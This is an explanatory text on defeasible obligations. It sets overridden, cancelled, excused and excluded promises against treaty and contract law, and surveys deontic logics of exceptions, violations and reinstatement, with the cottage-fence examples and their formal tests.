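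An excluded reason is defeated but still counts. Adams describes a judge who must impose a minimum sentence although the details of the case call for leniency. The sentencing rule bars her from weighing those details, but she rightly regrets the sentence, because they still count in the defendant's favour. An excluded reason therefore resembles a cancelled one in that making it stronger does not change what the agent should do, but it can leave regret, as an overridden reason can.

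Adams thinks that Raz identified a real phenomenon but explained it wrongly. Raz held that exclusionary reasons concern what motivates the agent. But people who promise to collect someone from the airport take on a duty to be there, not a duty to have certain motives. Adams's most serious objection is that people cannot choose which of their reasons to act on in the way they can choose what to do, so a reason to act for a particular reason would require something impossible.

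Adams proposes instead that an exclusionary reason disqualifies another reason from counting in a particular kind of choice, much as American courts keep illegally obtained evidence from a jury even when it is perfectly reliable. On this account, exclusion differs from undercutting in what the defeating fact is about. If a hamburger has something rotten in it, that fact is about the burger, and it undercuts the burger's tastiness as a reason to eat it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is just as tasty, but its taste has no bearing on the kind of choice Kelly is making. The friend's call clearly undercuts, because it changes the promise. If the promiser had instead undertaken to ignore all social engagements when deciding whether to work that day, her promise to the friend would be unchanged, and she would have to tell him why she was ignoring it.

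### Knoks's three models

In *Moral Principles* (2021), Knoks asks what form moral principles must take to allow for such differences. In the test case, which is close to Ross's, someone has promised to have dinner with a friend and on the way comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. If "keep your promises" and "help those in need" both yield unqualified conclusions about what she ought to do, then she ought to dine with her friend and ought to save the child. Since she cannot do both, standard deontic logic implies that every act is obligatory for her.

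One remedy is to treat the principles as contributory, so that each gives only some support to an act. Knoks represents a situation as a set of facts W, a set of rules D and an ordering ≤ of the rules by weight. Write p for "she promised", d for "she dines", c for "a child is drowning" and s for "she saves the child". The rules are p → d and c → s, and in this situation the second is heavier. What she ought to do follows in stages:

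- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts in W. Both rules are.
- A triggered rule is outweighed if there is another triggered rule that conflicts with it and has at least as much weight. The promise rule is outweighed.
- A rule binds if it is triggered and nothing outweighs it. Only the rescue rule binds.
- She ought to do whatever follows from the conclusions of the binding rules, so she ought to save the child.

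The promise rule remains triggered throughout, and Knoks defines reasons in terms of triggered rules, so p is still a reason for d, although an outweighed one. This matches Ross's view. The definition has an awkward consequence for ties, because two conflicting rules of equal weight each count as outweighed by the other, and neither binds. If Thomson's promiser has one banana and has made equally strong promises to C and D, the model does not even imply that she ought to give it to one or the other.

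Another remedy is to write exceptions into the principles. In the hedged model, the promise rule becomes "if she promised, she ought to dine, unless a child is drowning". Knoks calls a rule admissible if it is triggered and none of its exceptions holds. Here the promise rule is triggered but not admissible, so again she ought only to save the child.

The contributory model has trouble with a promise extracted by threats, such as a promise to dine with the person making them. It can defeat a triggered rule only with a heavier one, perhaps "if someone forced you to promise an act, that counts against doing it". The model then gives the right verdict about what to do, but it leaves the threatened person with some reason to go to the dinner, and Knoks thinks she has none. As with Dancy's objection, a defender of Ross could rewrite the premise as "she freely promised", so that the rule would never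 be triggered and she would have no reason to go.

Knoks's own solution is a mixed model, in which rules have weights and may also have exceptions. A rule is undercut when one of its exceptions holds, and a consideration counts as a reason only if its rule is triggered and not undercut. If t is the threat, the rule becomes "p supports d, unless t", so an extorted promise is no reason at all. The model can therefore distinguish the accident, which triggers a heavier rule, from the telephone call, which releases the promisor and so counts as an exception.

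The three models are partly equivalent. Knoks proves that every hedged situation has an equivalent mixed one, with the same verdicts about what one ought to do and which considerations defeat which. Conversely, a mixed situation has an equivalent hedged one if it is what Knoks calls regular, meaning that no rule has the premise of a conflicting rule among its exceptions. The contributory model is equivalent to the part of the hedged model in which exceptions only settle conflicts.

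In the hedged model, we can't tell overriding from cancelling by asking whether an exception is written into the rule, because both the accident and the release are exceptions. They differ in whether the exception is also the premise of a conflicting rule. "There are people to help" supports an act incompatible with going to lunch, so it outweighs the promise, whereas "He has released her" supports no such act, so it undercuts the promise.

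A single fact might both outweigh a reason and undercut it, though Knoks admits to having found only controversial examples. In the paper's case, an infallible oracle tells someone that a red-looking object is blue, which arguably outweighs and undercuts the evidence of her eyes. Promising may give a clearer example. Suppose the friend sends a message: "Don't come to lunch. Please fetch my sister from the station instead." The message supports an incompatible act, so the hedged model classifies the lunch promise as outweighed but still a reason to go. Yet she plainly no longer has a duty to go to lunch. The mixed model can give the right answer, because it can list the message both as an exception to the promise rule and as the premise of a heavier rule. Someone who prefers the hedged model could treat the release and the request in the message as separate facts. That seems reasonable enough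 in this case, but the model then gives correct answers only after someone has worked out which part of the message cancels the promise.

### Treaties under strain

Courts also have to decide whether an obligation has ended or someone merely has an excuse for not performing it, and what happens afterwards. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and then abandoned it, arguing that the project endangered the region's water and wildlife and that this amounted to a "state of ecological necessity". In May 1992 it gave notice that it was terminating the treaty.

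The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. It found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent in 1989, that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as purifying river water for Budapest, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The Court added that if the plea had succeeded, Hungary would not have incurred responsibility for stopping work, but its obligations would still have been binding, because necessity never terminates a treaty. The treaty might lie "dormant" while the necessity lasted, and the duty to comply would revive when it ended. To end the treaty, the parties would have to agree, or one of them would need one of the limited grounds that the law of treaties allows.

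The International Law Commission's articles rest on the same distinction. They list circumstances, such as necessity, distress and force majeure (an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible), in which a state does not act wrongfully by failing to perform an obligation. According to the commentary, these circumstances "do not annul or terminate the obligation". Under Article 27, the state may have to comply again if and to the extent that the circumstance no longer exists. For example, if a flood recedes enough to allow half the work, the state must do that half.

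The Commission distinguishes excuse from cancellation most sharply in cases of impossibility. Force majeure temporarily excuses a state from a particular obligation. Impossibility can end a treaty only if something indispensable to carrying it out has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, and even then at least one party must decide to terminate it. A flood could therefore excuse a state for a season or give it a ground for ending the treaty, depending on what the flood destroyed.

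The remarks about revival in the Danube case were hypothetical, since there was no necessity to come to an end. The Commission's commentary describes another case, in which revival decided the outcome. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific atoll of Hao, but then removed both. An arbitral tribunal accepted that a medical emergency excused the removal of one officer, Major Mafart, but held that France had breached its obligation by failing to send him back when the emergency was over. The old duty became binding again without a new agreement.

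### Frustrated contracts and repealed statutes

In English contract law, by contrast, an unforeseen event frustrates a contract when it makes performance impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. In the usual example, *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), a music hall burned down before the days for which someone had hired it, and the court released both sides. Frustration ends a contract automatically and permanently. In *Hirji Mulji v Cheong Yue Steamship* (1926), the government had requisitioned a ship that its owners were due to hire out in March 1917. When the ship came free in 1919, the owners tried to hold the charterers to the agreement. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, decided that the requisition had already ended the contract, so the ship's return could not revive it.

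Businesses often want a contract to be suspended rather than ended, and they can provide for this in a force majeure clause. Such a clause typically lists events such as war, strikes and floods, and suspends the affected duties while the event lasts. It may also let either party withdraw if the interruption exceeds a stated period. If the clause covers what has happened, the doctrine of frustration will generally not apply. The same strike can therefore suspend one contract and end another, depending on their terms.

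Repeal is the clearest legal case of an obligation that does not return when the act that cancelled it is itself cancelled. Suppose Parliament passes a statute requiring shops to close on Sundays, repeals it ten years later, and then repeals the repealing statute. Shops may still open on Sundays, because under section 15 of the United Kingdom's Interpretation Act 1978, the repeal of a repealing enactment does not revive the earlier law unless Parliament adds words reviving it. Section 108 of Title 1 of the United States Code sets the same rule for Acts of Congress.

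The rule that repealing a repeal does not revive the original statute seems to be a legislative choice rather than part of the logic of cancellation. In the eighteenth century, William Blackstone gave the opposite rule as the law of England, under which repealing the repealing statute revived the original without any special words. Legislatures replaced that rule because they found the new one more convenient, and they can still revive an old statute by expressly saying so. Promises are different. If the friend releases the promiser and then changes his mind, he cannot bind her again by withdrawing his release, because her duty depended on her having given her word. He has to ask again, and she has to agree. A release that she got by lying to him is different, as is an unconstitutional repeal in American law. American courts generally treat the old statute as having remained in force all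 along, since an invalid repeal could not remove it.

### Resumption and reinstatement

The word "revive" covers two different ways an obligation can become binding again. One is **resumption**, in which the circumstances that caused the conflict end and the duty applies as it did before. Suppose an ambulance reaches the accident at twenty to twelve, the crew take over, and the promiser still has time to get to her friend. She ought to go, because nothing now conflicts with her duty to meet him.

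Now suppose that no ambulance comes and she refuses to help the victims, although she still could. This is already wrong, but it would be worse if she also missed the lunch for no reason. If she will not help, it seems that she ought at least to keep her promise. The promise becomes binding again, although the conflict persists, because she is violating the duty that overrode it. This is called **reinstatement**. It can also occur when something else overrides the stronger duty while the victims still need help.

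The treaty cases are examples of resumption. The Court held that Hungary's duty would revive when the necessity ended, and France had to return Major Mafart when his emergency was over. Reinstatement would be at issue if Hungary had stopped work because of a real and continuing peril, then declined to do anything about it. The question would be whether Hungary was then obliged to go on building. Neither the judgment's remark about revival nor Article 27 answers this, since both concern what happens when the excusing circumstance has ended.

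The fact that an obligation resumes does not show that it stayed in force in the meantime. If a town bars cars from the square except on market days, and Tuesday is a market day, drivers must keep out again on Wednesday. This does not mean they had an outweighed duty to keep out on Tuesday, since the rule did not cover that day. If resumption were the only evidence, Hungary's treaty duties might likewise have been absent during the peril and present after it.

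Compensation seems to be better evidence, because it concerns the period when nobody was performing. Hungary acknowledged that a state of necessity would not exempt it from compensating its partner. A duty to pay for the interruption fits with an obligation that remained in force and was justifiably unfulfilled, just as amends seem to show that an overridden promise persists. Article 27 also leaves open whether a state with an excuse must compensate for material loss.

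The Commission's explanation weakens this evidence. It says the compensation is not reparation for a wrong but is meant to stop a state from defending its own interests at an innocent state's expense, which is close to the principle Lomasky applied to the hiker in the cabin. Hungary would then have to pay because it had benefited at Czechoslovakia's expense, whether or not its duty to build had lapsed. English contract law completely separates the duty to pay from the survival of the original obligation. Under the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943, someone who paid in advance can generally recover the money, and a court can order a party to pay for a valuable benefit already received, even though the contract no longer exists. The Danube case therefore supports the persistence of overridden duties mainly because the Court held directly that necessity would not have stopped Hungary's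 obligations from binding it.

### Telling the two apart

Someone who wants to know whether a particular promise is overridden or cancelled can ask four questions about it.

- Would the promise prevail if it mattered enough? If the friend were waiting for insulin that only she could bring, her promise might outweigh the needs of a lightly injured stranger. No increase in what was at stake for him would restore a promise from which he had freely released her, though it might give her some other reason to go.
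- Does the defeating fact support doing something else? An accident supports helping, while a release supports no particular use of the hour.
- If the defeating fact disappeared before noon, would she have to go without promising again? She would if an ambulance arrived, but not if the friend merely regretted letting her off.
- If she stays away without a word, may he reasonably ask for an explanation? After an accident he may. After a release he would be asking out of curiosity.

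All four answers agree in Ross's example and in the plain case of release, but they conflict when a landslide blocks the only road at eleven. She cannot get there however much the appointment matters, and the landslide gives her no reason to do anything else in particular. These two answers suggest that the promise is cancelled. The other two suggest that it is still in force, because she ought to set out at once if workmen clear the road at half past eleven, and ought to ring her friend to explain if they do not.

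The landslide does not fit either category well, because there is no competing duty to outweigh her promise and nothing ends it. Like a state that relies on force majeure, she is still bound but has an excuse for not performing. The questions about importance and rival acts are useful for detecting when one duty outweighs another, but they cannot distinguish a cancelled promise from an excused one, or from an excluded one such as the engagement she had committed to ignoring when deciding whether to work.

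The question about the fact disappearing also has a weakness, because it cannot distinguish a duty that resumes from one that was in force throughout. If she had promised to come only in dry weather, and the rain stopped at half past eleven, she would have to go without making a new promise, even though he had no claim to her company while it rained. That leaves the question about explanations, the only one of the four that concerns what she owed him during the interruption. It supports the view that the landslide left the promise in force. Someone who thinks that a person cannot have a duty to do the impossible will reply that she has to ring him only because friends should not leave each other waiting, and that she would have to do so even if the landslide had cancelled the promise.

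## How does violating a rule differ from falling under an exception to it?

Anyone who hears that Tweety is a bird can reasonably assume that Tweety flies, because birds fly. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, they should drop the assumption. "Birds fly" then has no bearing on Tweety, and it would be odd to say that Tweety is still supposed to fly. A driver doing 50 in a 30 zone also departs from a rule, but the speed limit still applies to her, which is why she can get a fine.

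In 1995 van der Torre and Tan named these two relations. A rule is **cancelled** when an exception leaves it with no force in a particular case, as "birds fly" has none for penguins. The rule still applies to other cases, such as sparrows, whereas a friend who releases someone from a promise ends the promise altogether. An obligation is **overshadowed** when it has been violated and is still in force but no longer guides action. A driver who has just sped for a mile cannot now make that mile lawful, so the speed limit can no longer guide her through it, but she still has to pay the fine.

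The difference has a logical basis. "Tweety flies" contradicts "Tweety does not fly", so someone who learns the second has to give up the first. But "she ought to drive at 30" is consistent with "she is driving at 50". As van der Torre notes, this is why logicians represent "ought" with a modal operator, which concerns other possible situations as well as the actual one.

Obligations can have exceptions. A fire engine on its way to a fire may lawfully drive at 50 through a zone with a lower speed limit. Someone who knows only that a vehicle was doing 50 there cannot tell whether the driver broke the limit or was exempt from it, and a logic of obligation needs to represent the difference.

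### The cottage rules

Prakken and Sergot's *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996) discusses an example about holiday cottages that includes both a violation and an exception. In the version restated in their *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, there must be no fence, if there is a fence it must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has obeyed the colour rule but still has to pay any fine for having a fence, while a seaside owner with a fence owes nothing.

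The rule about colour is a **contrary-to-duty obligation**, a rule about what to do when another obligation is violated. The philosopher James Forrester gave another example in 1984, that you should not kill, but if you kill, you should do it gently. Someone who kills gently obeys the second rule but still violates the first. Several logicians had proposed that a contrary-to-duty rule defeats the rule whose violation it regulates, much as "penguins do not fly" defeats "birds fly". Prakken and Sergot object that such a logic cannot express why the inland owner has to pay.

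Van der Torre and Tan replaced the sea with a dog, and the permission to have a fence with a requirement to have a white one. An owner can decide whether to keep a dog but not where the sea is, and van der Torre wanted every condition to be under someone's control. Let f mean that there is a fence, w that there is a white fence, and g that there is a dog. The rules are:

- O(not-f|T): there ought to be no fence (the ban)
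- O(w|f): if there is a fence, there ought to be a white one (the colour rule)
- O(w|g): if there is a dog, there ought to be a white fence (the dog rule)

Their intended verdicts on the various cottages are as follows.

| | No dog | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| No fence | breaks no rule | breaks the dog rule |
| White fence | breaks the ban | breaks no rule |
| Fence of another colour | breaks the ban and the colour rule | breaks the dog rule and the colour rule |

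In the row for white fences, the same fence is a violation at the cottage without a dog and entirely proper at the cottage with one. O(not-f|f) should therefore follow from the rules, and O(not-f|f and g) should not. O(not-f|f) looks strange because it requires that there be no fence given that there is one, but it is meant to express that the fence is a violation. Whether an owner with a dog and a black fence also breaks the ban on fences depends on whether an overridden obligation returns when someone violates the one that overrode it.

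### Testing for an exception

Strengthening the condition without restriction takes us from the ban to both formulas, which would make the dog owner guilty for having the fence that the dog rule requires. On the restricted version that van der Torre examines first, one may go from O(a|b) to O(a|b and c) unless the rules include some O(a′|b′) that meets three conditions:

- a and a′ cannot both be true
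- b and c together imply b′, so the competing rule applies in the narrower situation
- b′ implies b, but b does not imply b′, so the competing rule has the narrower condition

This is a test of **specificity**, the principle that the rule with the narrower condition prevails. In the philosopher John Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. The asparagus rule meets all three conditions, so we cannot infer that you ought not to eat asparagus with your fingers.

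The test also gives the right answer about the dog. To get from the ban to O(not-f|f and g), we would have to add "there is a fence and a dog" to a rule that has no condition. The dog rule blocks this step because it requires a fence, it applies when there is a dog, and "there is a dog" is narrower than no condition.

However, the colour rule also meets the three conditions at the cottage without a dog. It requires a white fence, which is incompatible with having no fence. It applies whenever there is a fence, so it is more specific than the ban, which has no condition. The test therefore also blocks the step from the ban to O(not-f|f), treating any fence as an exception to the ban. Nobody could then violate it, and a colour rule that a council added to limit the ugliness of illegal fences would exempt every fence from the ban.

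One remedy is to add a fourth condition, that a and b′ can be true together. The dog rule still counts as an exception, because a cottage can have a dog and no fence, but the colour rule no longer does, because a cottage can't both have a fence and lack one. Van der Torre considered this remedy ad hoc in his thesis, although Parent and van der Torre include the condition in the test without comment in 2017. The condition does have a rationale, because an exception can apply while everyone is obeying the rule, as when someone without a fence buys a dog, whereas a contrary-to-duty rule applies only when somebody has broken the rule.

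Even with this addition, the test is a simplification. As van der Torre admits, it ignores background knowledge and does not allow for several rules together overriding one. Without background knowledge, the test cannot, for instance, classify a rule about spaniels as more specific than a rule about dogs.

### Violation detection

Van der Torre prefers a remedy based on the nature of obligation. Breaking an obligation should never be enough to remove it, so we may always infer O(a|b and not-a) from O(a|b). Parent and van der Torre call this pattern **violation detection**. We can use it to infer "given that you are speeding, you ought to keep to the speed limit" from "you ought to keep to the speed limit", and to infer O(not-f|f) directly from the ban.

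This pattern does not make the dog owner's fence a violation. For that, we would first need O(not-f|g), the claim that a dog owner ought to have no fence, and then add the fence by violation detection. But the dog rule blocks O(not-f|g), so we cannot apply violation detection to it. The original three-part test and violation detection therefore give the intended answers for both cottages.

This depends on the order of the steps. Suppose we first infer O(not-f|f) by violation detection and then strengthen it to O(not-f|f and g). The test now compares the dog rule with a rule whose condition is "there is a fence". Having a dog does not imply having a fence, so the dog rule is no longer more specific and does not block the step. The dog owner then counts as violating the rule against fences after all. Adding the fourth condition to the test does not prevent this, because the problem is in how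 the test compares the conditions. To avoid it, we have to run the test from the original rule, never from an obligation already derived.

The reverse inference, from O(a|b and not-a) to O(a|b), is also unsafe. In Parent and van der Torre's example, a passenger must have a ticket if she travels by metro. Violation detection lets us infer, unobjectionably, that she ought to have a ticket if she travels by metro without one. But "she travels by metro without a ticket" is equivalent to "she travels by metro or has a ticket, and she has no ticket". Applied to this second description, the reverse inference implies that anyone who travels by metro or has a ticket ought to have a ticket. Someone who bought a ticket and stayed at home would then have been obliged to buy it.

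A more fundamental objection is that O(not-f|f) conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", since there cannot be no fence if there is a fence. Many traditional logics accept O(a|a) for any a that is possible, and O(f|f) rules out O(not-f|f). Such a logic cannot represent the ban as still applying once someone builds a fence.

The objection relies on reading the condition as a fixed point from which the agent must now choose. There are two other ways to read the formula. On what Parent and van der Torre call the temporal interpretation, it is about what should happen next, as in "if the light is on, turn it off", so the owner should take the fence down. On the violability interpretation, it records that the fence breaks a rule. Both interpretations make sense for a fence, which the owner can remove. But a killing cannot be undone, so "Given that he has killed, he ought not to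 kill" makes sense only as a statement that the killing was wrong. Parent and van der Torre add that a logic with the violability interpretation can also express the temporal one, by using one letter for the light's being on now and another for its being on a moment later. They think it is much harder to represent every violation in a logic with the temporal interpretation.

### When no other rule is to blame

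The mistake about the colour rule came from treating every narrower rule that conflicts with the ban as an exception to it. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle showing that contrary-to-duty cases can go wrong even without such a rule. In the puzzle, a man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.

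In the best case he goes and tells them he is coming, so it seems to follow that he ought to tell them. Strengthening the condition by adding "if he does not go" then implies that he ought to tell them he is coming even if he does not go. This contradicts his last instruction, which is not to tell them if he does not go. The specificity test seems to solve the problem because the last instruction has a narrower condition than the unconditional obligation to tell them, and so blocks the step.

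Van der Torre argues that this is the right result for the wrong reason. If we delete the last instruction, nothing blocks the step, and the man who stays at home ought to announce a visit he will not make. The test also fails to block the conclusion if the first obligation holds only when his neighbours have invited him, because "he does not go" is then neither narrower nor broader than "they invited him".

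The conclusion is wrong because the obligation to tell them rests on the assumption that he is going. Van der Torre attaches this assumption to the derived obligation, which becomes "he ought to tell them, unless he does not go". His staying at home is then enough to stop the inference, without any competing rule. Van der Torre calls this **factual defeat**. The man's duty to go is still in force while he stays at home, and he is violating it.

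Violation detection is also useful when people disagree about which rules are exceptions. In Marvin Belzer's 1986 Reykjavik scenario, an agent should not tell a secret to Reagan and should not tell it to Gorbachev, but if he tells one of them he should tell the other. If the instruction to tell the other man is an exception to the ban on telling him, an agent who tells both has broken no rule. But the two bans together imply that he ought not to tell both men. By violation detection, this obligation still holds once he has told both, so he has violated it.

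That settles the case in which the agent tells both, but not the case in which he has told only Reagan. The ban on telling Gorbachev might lapse when the agent has told Reagan and apply again once he has told both. This is odd, because an exception for a situation normally covers the more specific situations within it. But if it must always do so, the ban cannot have lapsed, and the agent ought both to tell Gorbachev and not to tell him. Van der Torre concludes that the scenario is ambiguous and that we need further principles to choose between the readings.

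### Ranking situations by normality and by ideality

The patterns so far describe which inferences to allow. *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre 1995) proposes a way to explain these patterns, and van der Torre develops it in his thesis. The proposal ranks possible situations by **normality**, which places ordinary circumstances above exceptional ones, and separately by **ideality**, which places situations in which people do as they should above those in which they do not.

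Under the cottage rules, cottages without dogs are normal and cottages with dogs are exceptional. Among the normal cottages, those with no fence are the most ideal, those with a white fence come next, and those with a fence of another colour come last. Among the exceptional cottages, those with a white fence are the most ideal, and all the others rank equally below them. The white-fenced cottage with a dog is less usual than the cottage with neither dog nor fence but exactly as ideal, so its owner has done nothing wrong.

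To find out whether O(a|b) holds, we take the most normal situations in which b and a are true, and the most normal ones in which b is true and a is not. The obligation holds if none of the situations without a is at least as ideal as any of those with a. This gives the intended verdicts:

- **The ban.** The most normal cottages with no fence have no dog, and neither do the most normal cottages with a fence. The fenced ones are all less ideal, so there ought to be no fence.
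- **A fence and no information about a dog.** There are no fenceless cottages among the fenced ones. When b rules out a in this way, the definition allows us to take any group of situations in which a is true. We compare ordinary fenced cottages with ordinary fenceless ones, and the fenced ones again do worse. O(not-f|f) holds, and the fence is a violation.
- **A fence and a dog.** The fenced cottages with dogs include those with white fences, which are as ideal as any cottage can be. No fenceless cottage is better than these, so O(not-f|f and g) fails.

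A single ranking of situations from best to worst could not produce these results. Suppose an obligation holds when the best situations that meet its condition are all as it requires. The ban then implies that the best cottages have no fence, and the dog rule implies that the best cottages with dogs have a fence. So no cottage with a dog is among the best, which means people ought not to keep dogs, although the cottage rules do not forbid them. The parallel conclusion about killing is reasonable, which is why a single ranking works well for gentle murder.

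### Presuming a violation

An inspector who sees a fence from the road may not know whether there is a dog behind it. Under the definition, she should treat the fence as a violation, because the most normal fenced cottages, which have no dog, are selected before cottages are compared by how ideal they are. If the most ideal fenced cottages were selected first, they would be those with a dog and a white fence, and the ban would not apply to any fence she saw.

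When a case could be either a violation or an exception, Van der Torre presumes a violation, because a criminal should have as little opportunity as possible to claim that her behaviour was merely exceptional. Evidence can defeat this presumption. Once the inspector has met the dog, for example, the ban has no force against the owner.

This reason is about the incentives of people who break rules, so nothing like it applies to birds. Not every legal system accepts it for every rule. In English magistrates' courts, a defendant who relies on an exception or exemption generally has to prove that it covers him. A motorist charged with driving without a licence, for example, has to show that he had one. But if someone charged with assault produces some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution has to disprove it. The choice between these presumptions seems to depend on how easily each side can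 prove the point and how bad it would be to convict an innocent person. Van der Torre's presumption suits rules about licences and fences better than rules about assault.

### Three types of defeat

Van der Torre distinguishes the ways an obligation can fail to settle what someone should do, and classifies each by whether it overshadows the obligation or cancels it.

| Type of defeat | Example | Overshadows | Cancels |
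|---|---|---|---|
| Factual defeat | a fence and no dog | yes | no |
| Strong overriding | a white fence and a dog | no | yes |
| Weak overriding | Ross's accident | yes | yes |

In **strong overriding**, a more specific rule marks out an exception to a general one. Logics of default reasoning usually base such exceptions on probability. Most birds fly, for example, but penguins are exceptional birds. Someone who eats asparagus with her fingers has nothing to regret or apologize for, because the general rule against eating with the fingers does not cover asparagus.

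In **weak overriding**, both obligations apply but one has priority, as in Ross's accident example. Van der Torre counts the promise as cancelled because it no longer creates an actual obligation, and as overshadowed because the prima facie obligation remains. If the promisee released the promisor, neither obligation would remain.

In weak overriding, the more specific obligation need not take priority. Van der Torre gives the example of a general obligation to keep a promise and an obligation to prevent a disaster if one is about to occur. The second is both more specific and stronger, but he points out that the priority could have been reversed. If the "disaster" were a burnt cake, the promise would take priority, even though the obligation about the cake would still be more specific. In strong overriding, by contrast, the more specific obligation always takes priority.

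We cannot tell from the formulas alone which type of overriding is involved. "No fence" and "a white fence if there is a dog" have the same form as "meet your friend" and "help if there has been an accident". Van der Torre therefore uses a separate symbol for prima facie obligations, but to choose the right symbol we have to know why a rule exists. Suppose the council bans fences because they block the neighbours' view, but requires dog owners to have one because the danger to children matters more. The neighbours still lose their view when someone buys a dog, so the ban looks like an outweighed obligation, and perhaps the dog owner should offer to keep the fence low. If the ban was only ever meant for cottages without dogs, she has no reason to make that offer.

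### Expectations and norms in description logic

Researchers have recently applied the idea of two rankings to description logics, which computer scientists use to define classes of things and reason about how the classes are related. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, July 2026) extends a standard description logic with statements about what members of a class usually are, what they ought to be, and what they may be. The extended logic ranks individuals by how well they match expectations and, independently, by how well they comply with norms.

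Together, the two rankings determine what the paper calls presumptive obligations. Members of a class C presumably ought to have a property D if, among the most typical members of C, all the most compliant ones have D. As in van der Torre's definition, we consider what is normal before what is ideal.

In the paper's example, adults usually work, and doctoral students are usually adults but usually do not work. Workers should pay taxes, and people who do not work should not. The procedure first collects the expectations that fit doctoral students, including that they do not work. It then applies the norms to people who fit this description, which gives the result that doctoral students presumably should not pay. For doctoral students who work, the procedure drops the expectation that they do not, and the result is that they presumably should pay.

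Without the ranking for expectations, the system confuses exceptions with violations. In an earlier example from the same paper, the norms are that doctoral students should not pay taxes but that those who work should. A working student falls under both norms and cannot comply with both, so no working student can be at the top of the ranking. On the paper's definition, this makes working students "exceptional", and it follows that nobody ought to be one. Killers are exceptional in the same sense, because killing is forbidden. The dog example raised the same difficulty. The combined example avoids it because its norms depend on whether someone works, and that students seldom work is an expectation, so a working student is unusual but breaks no norm.

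The system also uses what Casini and colleagues call the presumption of non-exceptionality. It treats things as no more exceptional than the available information requires, and applies the most general norms consistent with that information. For example, if doctoral students may not study part-time unless they work, and no special rule covers students with families, the system concludes that doctoral students with families may not study part-time.

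The approach's main practical attraction is that the extra reasoning takes little computation. The procedures run a series of queries on an ordinary description-logic reasoner, and the problem remains EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The system so far covers only reasoning about classes, and the paper leaves reasoning about individuals for later work.

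The system also lacks violation detection. An obligation holds for a class when the most compliant members of the class have the required property. All fenced cottages have fences, so "a fenced cottage ought to have no fence" is false as long as there are any fenced cottages. If we write the ban as a norm for cottages without dogs, a fenced cottage without a dog ranks lower in compliance. The ranking therefore reflects the violation, but the system cannot derive the obligation that the owner is failing to meet.

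## Why does an overridden promise become binding again when a rule with exceptions does not?

A cottage owner with a dog and a black fence has broken the rule that dog owners must have a white fence. It is less clear whether she has also broken the general ban on fences, which the dog rule overrode. If the ban works like a promise, she probably has, since someone who will not stop to help at an accident ought at least to keep the promise that stopping would have broken.

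Van der Torre and Tan think that the ban on fences does not work like a promise. They present the reinstatement of prima facie duties as a consequence of Ross's claim that an overridden duty stays in force. But a dog owner who cannot put up a white fence is not for that reason obliged to have no fence at all.

### Three patterns of inference

Van der Torre states three patterns that hold for prima facie obligations but not for rules with exceptions. In each, there is an obligation to do a. If b is the case, a stronger obligation overrides it and requires doing c and not doing a.

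- **Reinstatement (RI).** From O(a|T) and O(not-a and c|b), infer O(a|b and not-c). If b is the case and c does not happen, a is obligatory again.
- **Reinstatement by overriding (RIO).** From the same two obligations and O(not-c|b and e), infer O(a|b and e). If a further circumstance e brings with it an obligation not to do c, which overrides the stronger obligation, a is obligatory again.
- **Forbidden conflict (FC).** From O(a|T) and O(not-a and c|b), infer O(not-b|T). One ought not to bring about the circumstance in which the two obligations conflict.

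The weaker obligation may also have a condition of its own, which then carries over into each conclusion.

Parent and van der Torre illustrate RI with a child's bike left in the street. You ought not to take it. Then an elderly neighbour collapses with what may be a heart attack, and the nearest phone is a block away, so you ought to take the bike and go for help. If you are not going for help, you ought to leave the bike alone, because the neighbour's collapse justifies borrowing it only for that purpose.

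The ride round the park is essential to the example because RI adds something only when it is possible to violate both duties at once. That is impossible when the stronger obligation requires only not doing a. Suppose a driver who ought to keep to the speed limit ought to exceed it in an emergency. If she does not exceed it, she violates the stronger obligation and thereby complies with the weaker one, so the speed limit requires nothing more of her. For the same reason, Horty's asparagus example does not test RI, since anyone who refuses to use her fingers already obeys the general rule.

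RIO needs a similar precaution. Parent and van der Torre's example has three rules: you should not kill, you should kill in self-defence, and you should not kill in self-defence if your opponent is weak. The third rule alone implies that you should not kill a weak opponent, so this conclusion would hold even if the general ban on killing had vanished. A test of RIO needs a case in which defeating the stronger obligation does not itself settle whether to do what the weaker one requires.

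For FC, van der Torre imagines someone who has promised to go to a birthday party but does not want to go. She leaves her coffee machine on, so that when the party starts she has to rush home to prevent a fire. She is right to rush home, but leaving the machine on was already a violation.

### The promise, situation by situation

We can test all three patterns on one case. Suppose the promiser is due to meet her friend at noon, but a swollen stream threatens to flood the village library. She can prevent the flood by opening a sluice, but it is too far away for her to do both. Let k mean that she keeps the promise, d that the disaster threatens, and p that she prevents it. Her obligations are O(k|T) and O(not-k and p|d). Because she cannot do both p and k, the second is equivalent to O(p|d).

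A broken promise gets a penalty of 1, and an unprevented disaster gets a penalty of 2. If no disaster threatens, there is nothing to prevent, so five situations remain.

| Disaster threatens | What she does | Broken promise | Unprevented disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | meets her friend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | stays at home | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | opens the sluice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | meets her friend | 0 | 2 | 2 |
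| yes | stays at home | 1 | 2 | 3 |

To find out whether O(a|b) holds, we look only at the situations in which b is the case. O(a|b) holds if the lowest total charge among those with a is less than the lowest among those without a. This test determines actual obligations. The charges represent the prima facie obligations and apply in every situation.

- O(k|T) holds, because the cheapest situation in which she keeps the promise costs 0 and the cheapest in which she breaks it costs 1.
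- O(p|d) holds, at 1 against 2. So does O(not-k|d), which means that she has no actual obligation to meet her friend once the flood threatens.
- O(k|d and not-p) holds, at 2 against 3. If the library is going to flood anyway, she ought to meet her friend, as RI implies.
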